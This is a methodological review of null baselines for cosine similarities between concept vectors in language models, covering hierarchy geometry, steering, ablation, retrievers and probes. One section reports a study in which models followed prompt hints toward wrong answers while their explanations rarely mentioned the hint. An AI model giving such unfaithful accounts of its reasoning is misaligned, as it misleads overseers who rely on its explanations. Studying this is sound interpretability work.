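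*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Cosines don't change if only representations related by a rotation count as the same, but a plain cosine near zero has no fixed meaning if the representations can be related by any invertible matrix.

### Hierarchies, emotions and nonsense

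Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to categories that contain one another. Making a model more likely to mention an animal should not change the odds of a mammal against a bird, so the vector for "animal" should be orthogonal to the vector for "mammal" minus the one for "animal". They tested this on 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Their main model was Gemma 2B, whose vectors have 2,048 coordinates and whose vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. They whitened the unembedding rows, estimated a vector for each group with a variant of the linear discriminant, and found that the cosines predicted to be zero were close to zero.

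Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on categories that should not have this geometry. One set consisted of emotions, with word lists for joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Another consisted of nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". The plots for both sets showed the same orthogonality as the plots for animals. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier and shorter post, singles out joy and sadness, which should have a negative cosine because they are opposites. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced the unembedding with a random, untrained one and still found the geometry.

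Their explanation is that whitening makes almost all token vectors almost orthogonal. They illustrate this with a model that has six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions. Whitening can make the six token vectors exactly orthogonal, each with length 1. Now invent a hierarchy. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". If each category's vector is the average of its tokens, the predicted relations follow from arithmetic:

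- Blegg · lant is 1/3, because only a appears in both. Blegg · blegg is 3 × (1/3)², which is also 1/3. Blegg is therefore orthogonal to lant minus blegg.
- Blegg · nant is 1/3 too, so blegg is orthogonal to lant minus nant.
- Rube has no tokens in common with lant or nant, so blegg minus rube is also orthogonal to lant minus nant.

The post sums tokens instead of averaging them, so the first relation fails, because blegg · (lant − blegg) is 1 − 3 = −2. With averages, which have the lengths that Park and colleagues define, all the relations hold for a made-up hierarchy in a model that has learned nothing.

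Real models have many more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors orthogonal. But it does give them an identity covariance. By the effective-dimension formula, the cosine between two random tokens in 2,048 dimensions then has a standard deviation of about 1/sqrt(2,048), or 0.022, if their lengths are similar. This is true of any unembedding, trained or untrained, so the whitening itself makes tokens nearly orthogonal on average.

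Golechha and colleagues make a similar objection to a second claim, that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a geometric solid. Random points in a space with thousands of dimensions almost never fall inside the solid formed by other points, so almost any set of categories will form the corners of one.

### The reply and its controls

Park replied that the plot for joy and sadness had never used an estimate of the joy vector. When he estimated both vectors from the critics' word lists, their cosine was 0.2246. That is about ten standard deviations above zero in 2,048 dimensions, so the two vectors are neither orthogonal nor opposite. A shared component for emotion could explain the positive value, as it could for Jeong's happy and sad vectors. The original team also told the critics that some contexts should make both happy and sad words more likely, so the theory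 does not predict a negative cosine.

Park agreed that the first version of the hierarchy paper had too few baselines, and the team added several. The table gives the cosine between a parent category's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's. The theory predicts that this cosine is zero.

| Vectors | All words used, so the child's words are a subset of the parent's | Random 70% of words, chosen separately for each category |
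|---|---|---|
| Original unembedding | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Original unembedding, random category as parent | Far from 0 | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled unembedding | Near 0 | About −0.2 |

Park and colleagues take the random parents as evidence that high-dimensional geometry alone does not produce the zeros. This is correct, because two unrelated vectors do not give a cosine of zero here. If child and parent are orthogonal and equally long, the child minus the parent has a cosine of −0.71 with the parent, because the parent is subtracted. The isotropic null of 1/sqrt(d) is therefore the wrong baseline for this cosine.

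The zeros in the shuffled row come from the subset relation, as in the six-token example. The paper's own appendix derives this with random vectors, which supports the critics' point that a cosine near zero is no evidence of meaning when all the child's words are also the parent's.

The last column tests whether anything remains once the subset relation is broken. For shuffled words, the size of the departure from zero is predictable. If the parent has R times as many words as the child, and each sample contains 70% of its category, treating the words as orthogonal vectors of equal length gives

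cosine ≈ −0.3 / sqrt(R − 0.4)

For R = 2.5 this is −0.21, close to the reported value. The parent's sample misses 30% of the child's words, and after shuffling, those words have nothing in common with the parent. In the real unembedding, they still resemble the other animal words, so the cosine stays near zero.

The zero cosine is good evidence that animal words share a component, but weaker evidence about hierarchies. Under the theory, every animal word has the same dot product with the animal vector, so the average of any group of animal words does too, even a meaningless group such as animals whose names start with a vowel. Subtracting the animal vector from that average leaves a vector orthogonal to the animal vector. The zero cosine therefore tests whether the model represents "animal" linearly, but it would not distinguish mammals from an arbitrary subset of animals.

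Several of the paper's results do not depend on near-orthogonality, and the critique leaves them standing:

- Vectors fitted on 70% of a category's words also identified the held-out words. Their projections onto the vector were close to the predicted value of 1, and those of random words were close to 0. With shuffled unembeddings, the held-out words also fell to about 0.
- Sibling categories such as mammal and bird had clearly positive cosines in the real unembedding and cosines near zero in the shuffled one. Whitening had therefore not made everything orthogonal.
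- Adding the plant-to-animal vector raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, and shifted reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. The second shift had a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs, so individual pairs could still move noticeably.
- Centring the unembedding without whitening it gave cosines that were not close to zero, so the choice of inner product matters.

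*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* appeared on the ICLR conference's blog site in April 2025, after the new controls, and still describes the orthogonality results as trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. That description fits the comparisons with nested word lists, but not the held-out words or the sibling cosines. The theory also covers only the last layer, and Park and colleagues call the geometry of internal layers, where most concept vectors come from, an important open question.

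### Keeping the eigenvalues and randomising the directions

The effect of whitening a space depends on both the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors of its covariance. If the causal inner product captures something about meaning, the directions of the eigenvectors should matter. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested this in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* with a matched-spectrum randomisation. They repeated the whole analysis using a fake covariance with the same eigenvalues as the real one but randomly rotated eigenvectors.

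They applied the test to moving concept vectors between languages. A concept's vector in one language should match its vector in another after a suitable rotation. Their method whitens both languages' spaces before finding the rotation, and they compared it with the rotation alone. They tested 17 models on four language pairs, for 68 combinations, with five random versions of the fake covariance. Real whitening beat the plain rotation 50.3% of the time, and fake whitening beat it 51.0% of the time (p = 0.95).

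The experiment gives no sign that the real eigenvectors help, but it is limited evidence against the causal inner product. Both kinds of whitening barely improved on the plain rotation, so there was almost no benefit for the eigenvectors to explain. The p-value of 0.95 also means only that the test found no difference, which is weaker evidence than an equivalence test could give. The paper's formula multiplies concept vectors by the inverse square root of the unembedding covariance. In the theory of Park and colleagues, this transformation applies to unembedding rows, and activations need its inverse. If the transported vectors came from activations, as they do in the paper's main extraction method, the experiment used a different geometry from the one it was meant to test.

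Acharya and colleagues did not test orthogonality, but their randomisation could be used to do so. A researcher could whiten two concept vectors with the real covariance and with many fake ones that have random eigenvectors. The fake covariances leave a cosine roughly unchanged on average, so the cosine between the French and sarcasm vectors would stay at about 0.15, while the real covariance brings it to 0.004. That difference would show that the real eigenvectors cause the near-orthogonality. It would not show that the concepts are separate, since the near-orthogonality here comes from the large variance of text length.

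### Which covariance the vectors follow

The same study measured how much the vectors for 27 word-level concepts, such as male-to-female and verb tenses, align with the high-variance directions of the unembedding. The score is zero if a vector spreads its squared length across the eigenvectors of the unembedding's covariance in proportion to their variance, as covariance-matched draws do on average. It is negative if the vector puts more of its squared length in low-variance directions than this.

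Difference-in-means vectors from the last layer had an average score of −0.282 across the 17 models, so they lean away from the high-variance directions. Uniformly random directions also have negative scores, because they are chosen without regard to variance. In the Qwen models, for which the paper gives this baseline, random directions scored between −0.16 and −0.21, so a large part of the effect would appear with any arbitrary direction. Probes in Qwen2.5-3B scored −0.185, close to the random baseline of −0.175. By a second measure, the concept vectors in the two Llama 3.2 models and OLMoE leaned no further towards the low-variance directions than random ones did.

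Vectors built from the unembedding rows behaved differently. Acharya and colleagues compared concept differences, such as "queen" minus "king", with the differences between 1,000 random pairs of tokens. In four models, the concept differences scored between 0.05 and 0.10 and the random pairs between −0.07 and −0.12. We would expect unembedding and activation-space vectors to behave differently under the theory of Park, Choe and Veitch, which multiplies the row difference by the inverse covariance to get the activation-space vector. This shifts the vector's length towards low-variance directions.

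Random token pairs are a natural null for vectors built from unembedding rows, though the null distribution of cosines is slightly narrow if concept differences share high-variance directions that are weaker in random pairs. For vectors built from activations, null vectors drawn from the unembedding covariance would have most of their length in directions where the real vectors tend to have small components. This is another reason to use the covariance of the activations or of the pair differences.

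The isotropic null can also be wrong for concept vectors that avoid the high-variance directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about half of the average concept vector's squared length lay in the lowest-variance directions, which together carry only 0.1% of the unembedding's variance. These directions make up less than a tenth of the model's 3,584 dimensions. The cosine between two random vectors with this distribution of squared length would have a standard deviation of at least 0.028, compared with 0.017 under the isotropic null. The concepts were all single-word contrasts, with each word read in isolation, and the covariance was computed from the unembedding without subtracting its mean. The pattern may differ for concepts such as honesty, and in the middle layers where researchers usually measure them.

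## What published comparisons with random directions show

Four papers from 2026 compare their results with uniformly random directions. They cover steering vectors for text and images, the removal of concept directions, search engines, and probes for a model's knowledge. The arithmetic is correct in all four, but comparing with an isotropic null tests a narrower claim than a reader might assume. In a fifth paper, a stricter baseline changed the conclusion.

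### Text and image steering vectors

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* tests whether a steering vector built from sentences also works on pictures, and the reverse. The three models tested, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, each generate text and images with the same weights. For each of eight concepts, the researchers built 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a chef is sad" and "a chef is happy", and 100 pairs of pictures edited towards opposite ends of the concept. They averaged the differences between the pairs' members in each set to get a text vector and an image vector for each concept.

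To judge the size of the cosine between the two vectors, the researchers divide it by 1/sqrt(d), which is between 0.014 and 0.018 in these models. The table gives the cosines in the middle layers, with this ratio in brackets for UniAR. The last two columns give the transferred vector's steering effect in UniAR as a share of the effect of the vector built for that medium.

| Concept | Cosine, UniAR | Cosine, Emu3.5 | Cosine, Liquid | Text vector on images | Image vector on text |
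|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (blue to red) | 0.60 (39) | 0.19 | 0.36 | 100% | 47% |
| Emotion (sad to happy) | 0.47 (30) | 0.09 | 0.02 | 105% | 99% |
| Age (young to old) | 0.31 (20) | 0.07 | 0.05 | 129% | 74% |
| Cleanness (clean to dirty) | 0.20 (13) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 94% | 92% |
| Chaos (peaceful to chaotic) | 0.14 (9) | 0.00 | 0.07 | 77% | 90% |
| Depth (far to near) | 0.03 (2) | −0.01 | 0.08 | 85% | 96% |
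| Size (small to large) | −0.02 (−1) | −0.02 | −0.01 | 73% | 18% |
| Position (left to right) | −0.02 (−2) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 7% | not meaningful |

The chaos vectors in UniAR are almost the running example, with a cosine of 0.14 in 4,096 dimensions.

The steering results are the paper's main evidence, and they don't depend on any null distribution for the cosine. A language model judged which of two outputs showed more of a given pole, without knowing which one the researchers had steered. The pole in the question was chosen at random from the two, so the judge could not score well just by spotting damaged outputs. On average, the transferred vectors in UniAR's middle layers had 84% of the usual effect on images and 74% on text.

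The cosines predict this transfer only roughly. The two depth vectors are nearly orthogonal, yet each works well in the other medium. The colour vectors have the highest cosine, but the image vector has less than half the usual effect on text. Across 63 combinations of model, concept and layer range, the rank correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.38, but it varied from −0.27 to 0.76 between models and directions of transfer.

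In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the only significant correlations were for image vectors steering text. These correlations were 0.47 and 0.69 when the researchers measured transfer relative to the text vector's own effect. When they used the transferred vector's effect alone, the correlations fell to 0.04 and 0.35, and neither was significant.

Two random text activations in UniAR's middle layers have an average cosine of 0.75, and a text activation and an image activation average 0.65. As the researchers point out, this common mean cancels in their difference vectors, so it doesn't explain the cosine of 0.47 between the emotion vectors. The null distribution could still be much wider than 1/sqrt(d). Measuring its width would require the covariance of the pair differences in each medium, which these averages don't provide.

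The researchers also split each set of pairs in half and compared the vectors from the two halves. The cosine between them was at least 0.91 for every vector except the emotion and position image vectors in Emu3.5 and Liquid, where it was between 0.45 and 0.84. In UniAR, sampling noise could have lowered the cosines between text and image vectors by only about 5%. Even if the emotion image vector in Emu3.5 had the lowest value, 0.45, correcting for noise would raise its cosine with the text vector only from 0.09 to about 0.12. UniAR's text and image vectors for emotion have a cosine of 0.47, far below the minimum of 0.91 between halves, so they share a component but clearly point in different directions.

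### Why a sign-flip test would struggle here

A label-shuffle null would keep the text vector fixed and flip the signs of the image pairs at random. The high split-half cosines limit what this test could find. Suppose that the differences for one concept have an average m and scatter around it with total variance T. The vectors from two halves of 50 pairs then have an expected cosine of about

|m|² / (|m|² + T/50)

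If this is 0.91, T is about 4.9 times |m|², so the average difference accounts for about 17% of the squared length of a typical pair difference. Each sign-flipped vector keeps a random multiple of m, so its cosine with any fixed vector has a standard deviation of at least sqrt(0.17), or 0.41, times the real vector's cosine with that fixed vector.

The real cosine can therefore be at most about 2.4 (1/0.41) standard deviations from zero, whether it is 0.14 or 0.60. With a split-half cosine of 0.98, the limit would be 1.4 standard deviations. Subtracting the average difference before flipping the signs removes the limit.

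An unrelated-concept baseline would need no new data, because eight text vectors and eight image vectors already give 56 cosines between different concepts, along with the eight between matching ones. If the text vector for emotion were as close to the image vector for age as to the image vector for emotion, a cosine of 0.47 between the two emotion vectors would not show that the model shares a direction for emotion across text and images. The near-zero cosines for three concepts in UniAR are some reassurance, because they show that the method doesn't produce high cosines for everything.

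With only eight concepts, a rank for any single concept can't give a p-value below 1/8. A test of the average cosine across all eight true pairs can give one as low as about 0.000025, because there are 40,320 ways to match eight text vectors with eight image vectors. The test is imperfect because some of the concepts are related. For example, the picture edits for "large" and "near" both make the subject fill more of the frame.

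### Ratios that grow with the width of the model

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compares concept vectors with random directions by the effect of removing them, not by cosine similarity. For 17 concepts in 29 models, Henry built difference-in-means vectors from about 250 pairs of texts per concept, then removed each direction from the model's activations (directional ablation). He measured the concept's separation at the last layer, which is the distance between the two group means divided by the spread within the groups. Removing the concept vector reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. The median ratio between the two effects was 2,552.

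Most of this ratio comes from the number of dimensions. Let δ be the difference between the group means, u the unit vector to remove, and c the cosine between them:

1. Ablation replaces each activation h with h − (h · u)u, so the difference between the means becomes δ − (δ · u)u.
2. The squared length of this new difference is |δ|²(1 − c²). The ablation has removed a share c² of the squared distance.
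3. For a uniformly random u, c² averages 1/d.
4. If removing the concept vector has an effect E, the ratio to the random effect is about E divided by 1/d, or E × d.

The same 66.3% effect is therefore about 509 times the random effect in a model with 768 coordinates, 2,716 times in one with 4,096, and 3,395 times in one with 5,120.

This derivation covers only the distance between the means at the layer where the ablation is applied. Henry's measure also includes the spread within the groups, and he takes it after the model has processed the altered activations further. His data still follow the pattern closely. When he regressed the logarithm of the ratio on the logarithm of the width, the slope was 1.015, so doubling the width roughly doubles the ratio. Henry therefore treats the ratio as descriptive and not as an effect size.

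Any ratio to the average squared cosine between random directions has the same problem. A cosine of 0.15 gives a squared cosine of 0.0225, which is 92 times the random average at d = 4,096 but only 17 times at d = 768. For a fixed cosine, this ratio grows in proportion to d because it is the square of the number of standard deviations from zero, which grows with sqrt(d).

Ratios with tiny denominators also depend on how researchers summarise them. Dividing Henry's average concept effect by his average random effect gives about 950, far below the median ratio of 2,552. The Gemma models had the highest ratio in a pilot with seven concepts, which Henry interpreted as a sign of unusually precise representations, but the lowest in the full study. He now rejects his interpretations of both results because 250 pairs do not seem to be enough to estimate these models' directions well.

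The concept vector had a larger effect than any of the ten random directions in all 472 combinations of concept and model. This is a better summary because the count doesn't grow with width. The result is slightly weaker than it looks because ten draws can't give a p-value below 1/11 for any single combination, and because Henry had already excluded 21 combinations in which removing the concept vector did not reduce the separation.

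The result shows that removing just any direction doesn't destroy the separation, but it doesn't show that the effect is specific to the concept. Henry already has the vectors for the other 16 concepts, so he could test that by removing them.

Another result in the same paper depended on the choice of baseline. Henry tested whether a direction works better when taken from the layer just after it stops rotating from layer to layer. In 69.2% of 493 cases, this direction removed more of the separation than the direction from the layer where the separation peaks. But the later layer has an advantage, because the model has fewer layers left in which to rebuild the concept. Compared with directions from other layers at a similar depth, the chosen direction did better in only 53.3% of cases, which is consistent with chance.

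Henry also measured how far concept vectors rotate within a stretch of layers. The absolute cosine between the first and last directions averaged 0.285. Henry compared this with 0.970, the average cosine between two estimates of one direction from separate halves of the pairs, and concluded that the direction rotates substantially. He notes that the true reference value may be lower, because he measured 0.970 at the layer where the separation peaks, and estimates from the first layer are probably noisier. This kind of reference is the relevant one for a claim about change. The isotropic null would suggest that the two directions are closely related, because 0.285 is 18 standard deviations from zero in 4,096 dimensions.

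### A three-sigma threshold for text embeddings

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* compares several kinds of cosine with three standard deviations of the isotropic null, which is 0.108 in 768 dimensions. These include the cosine between the relevance direction and the direction from human-written to machine-written passages, and the average cosine between the human-to-machine differences of individual passages in one dataset.

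The paper's threshold describes a single pair of random directions, so it doesn't suit an average over many pairs, which varies much less. With 100 passages, there are 4,950 pairs of differences. If the differences pointed in random directions, the average cosine would have a standard deviation of about 0.0005. Three standard deviations would be 0.0015, about one seventieth of the paper's threshold.

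An average cosine well below 0.108 can also mean that the overall direction is very reliable. If the average cosine between individual differences is ρ, two independent averages of n differences have an expected cosine of

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ρ = 0.108 and n = 100, this cosine is 0.92. Even if ρ were 0.02, averages over 1,000 passages would have a cosine of about 0.95.

If one of the two average directions is uniformly random, 0.108 is the correct three-sigma value for their cosine. The paper treats this threshold only as a reference. Neither the threshold nor the paper's sign-flip test can show whether the similarity is specific to machine-written text. Comparing the relevance direction with directions for other style contrasts, such as formal versus informal passages, would test that.

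The researchers did test one possible confound, passage length. Machine-written passages in their data are often shorter than the human originals, so they lengthened them until the length difference reversed. Search engines trained on relevance labels still preferred the machine-written versions. The researchers also estimated the human-to-machine direction on other datasets and removed it from the embeddings. Across five search engines, this left between 10% and 67% of the original preference. Like the steering results for text and image vectors, this is better evidence of a connection than a cosine similarity any number of standard deviations from the random baseline.

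The researchers also correlated the search engines' scores with how predictable each passage is to a language model and how specific its words are, using about 57.6 million query-passage pairs. The correlations were all statistically significant but small, ranging from −0.033 to 0.012. A correlation is the cosine between two lists of numbers after subtracting each list's mean, so its standard deviation under independence is about 1/sqrt(n), or 0.00013 here. The correlation smallest in magnitude, 0.003, is therefore about 23 standard deviations from zero, although it accounts for less than 0.001% of the variance. The pairs are not independent, so 23 is an overestimate.

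### Probe subspaces and an 88.7-degree baseline

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026; a different team from the one that proposed the causal inner product) compares two probes on the same activations. The knowledge probe predicts the correct answer to a question, and the prediction probe predicts the answer that the model will choose. Each probe has one weight vector per answer option, so its weight vectors define a subspace of three or four dimensions.

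Principal angles measure the separation between the subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. These angles average about 88.7 degrees for random subspaces.

The isotropic null explains this value. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the squared cosines of the k principal angles add up to k²/d on average, so their root mean square is sqrt(k/d). In a model with 4,096 coordinates, this gives an angle of about 88.5 degrees for k = 3 and 88.2 degrees for k = 4. The average angle is slightly closer to 90 degrees because the average of unequal cosines is lower than their root mean square.

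The average angle between the two probes was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and rose to nearly 90 degrees in later layers. Park and colleagues conclude that the models represent knowledge and predictions along distinct directions.

The random baseline gives only weak support for this conclusion. An angle of 80 degrees has a cosine of 0.17, which is far above chance even though the angle looks nearly perpendicular. At about 88.7 degrees, the two probes are no closer than random subspaces, but noise might also put two probes for the same thing this far apart. Fitting two knowledge probes to separate halves of the questions would show what angle to expect when there is no real difference.

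The paper also reports centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two projections arrange the same set of activations, on a scale from 0 to 1. CKA was 0.4 to 0.8 between the two probe subspaces, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces. So the projections were related even where the weight vectors were nearly perpendicular. This can happen when activations vary along only some directions, which is also why Ying and colleagues found the plain cosine a poor guide to how similarly two probes behave.

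Park and colleagues also compared the prediction subspace with the unembedding rows for the answer symbols. At the layers where they intervened, the angle was about 65 to 70 degrees, and they describe the subspaces as clearly separated. That is true relative to 0 degrees, but the subspaces are strongly related relative to the random baseline.

Across eight benchmarks in Llama 3.1 8B, the angle between the two probes had a rank correlation of 0.976 with the knowledge-prediction gap, which is how often the knowledge probe's answer differs from the model's. Some of this correlation could come from accuracy alone, because higher accuracy tends to reduce both the angle and the gap. The two probes have the same label whenever the model answers correctly. Llama answered 85.0% of questions correctly on ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, but only 32.6% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8k, so the probes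 would tend to be closer on ARC-Challenge even if the model encoded nothing about the correct answer beyond its own choice.

A label-based baseline could separate these explanations. The researcher would randomly change as many of the model's answers as the model got wrong, then fit a third probe to the result. The angle between this probe and the prediction probe would show how far apart that many label changes push two probes when the changes are made without using the correct answers.

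Park and colleagues have stronger evidence that the knowledge probe finds something useful. They adjusted the activations so that the prediction probe's scores matched the knowledge probe's. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, this raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5%.

### Two baselines for one direction

Eftekharizadeh tested whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on a hint in the prompt, using both a covariance-matched and a label-shuffle baseline for the same direction. The two baselines gave different results. In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing the wrong answer it named by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned the hint.

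In the strongest case, the activations predicted which answer the hint named with an R² of 0.95. The fitted direction beat the covariance-matched one in all three random seeds, but a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced most of the original direction's effect with edits of similar size.

The baselines give different results because they keep different things fixed. A covariance-matched direction shares only the activations' overall pattern of variance, while a direction fitted to scrambled labels also shares the fitting method, the layer and the set of possible answers. Beating the covariance-matched baseline shows that the effect is larger than that of a typical high-variance direction. Beating the scrambled-label baseline by a clear margin would show that the identity of the hinted answer matters. Eftekharizadeh concluded only that his experiment had not shown that the explanation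 uses the hint, because the model might use it in a way that the direction he tested doesn't capture.

He compares effects by subtracting the baseline instead of dividing by it. If the scrambled direction reproduces 61 to 76% of the effect, at most 24 to 39% of the effect is specific to the hint. Unlike Henry's ratio, this difference does not become huge when the baseline effect is close to zero.

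Eftekharizadeh also measured how far each intervention moved the activations. Removing a direction changes an activation by its component along that direction, so two unit vectors can produce edits of very different sizes. In a fourth model, one result passed the test, but the real and control edits differed in size, and he reported that this difference could explain the result. Henry's random directions raise the same concern. On average, an activation's component along a uniformly random direction accounts for only 1/d of its squared length, so removing that component barely changes the activation. A control that made edits of the same size as the concept vector's would be harder to beat.

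### Matching the baseline to the claim

To judge a claim about a cosine, a reader needs the raw cosine, the mean and standard deviation of the null distribution, the number of draws, and the number of comparisons the researcher made. A complete report of the running example, with invented reference values, might be: "The vectors have a cosine of 0.15. The cosines of u with 200 other concepts, built in the same way, had a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and 64 of them were at least 0.15 (p = 0.32). We compared one pair at one layer, both chosen in advance."

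The table lists the baseline that tests each claim and what to report in addition to these five numbers. For claims about effects, the raw effects replace the cosine.

| Claim | Baseline that tests it | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| At least one vector is not a uniformly random direction | Isotropic null, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/sqrt(d), which needs no draws | The number of dimensions |
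| The vectors are closer than typical high-variance directions | Covariance-matched null | Which texts gave the covariance, how many there were, and the effective dimension |
| The second concept's labels, and not noise in its texts, bring its vector close to u | Label-shuffle null with u fixed and the second vector refitted in every shuffle | How closely the shuffled vectors resemble the real one, and whether the shuffle respects pairs and groups |
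| Two concepts have a specific connection | Unrelated-concept baseline | How the researcher chose the concepts, and the rank of the cosine from both sides |
| One concept has the same direction in two settings, or its direction changes | Cosine between estimates from separate halves of the data | The split-half cosine in each setting, and the size of the halves |
| Two concepts have separate directions | Equivalence test with a limit fixed in advance | The limit, the cosine corrected for noise, and its 90% interval |
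| The best of many layers or pairs shows a real similarity | The same search repeated in every null draw | The number of layers or pairs searched, and the spread of the null maxima |
| Steering or ablation has an effect specific to one concept | Directions from shuffled labels and from other concepts, with edits of the same size | The difference between the effects instead of their ratio, and the size of the edits |
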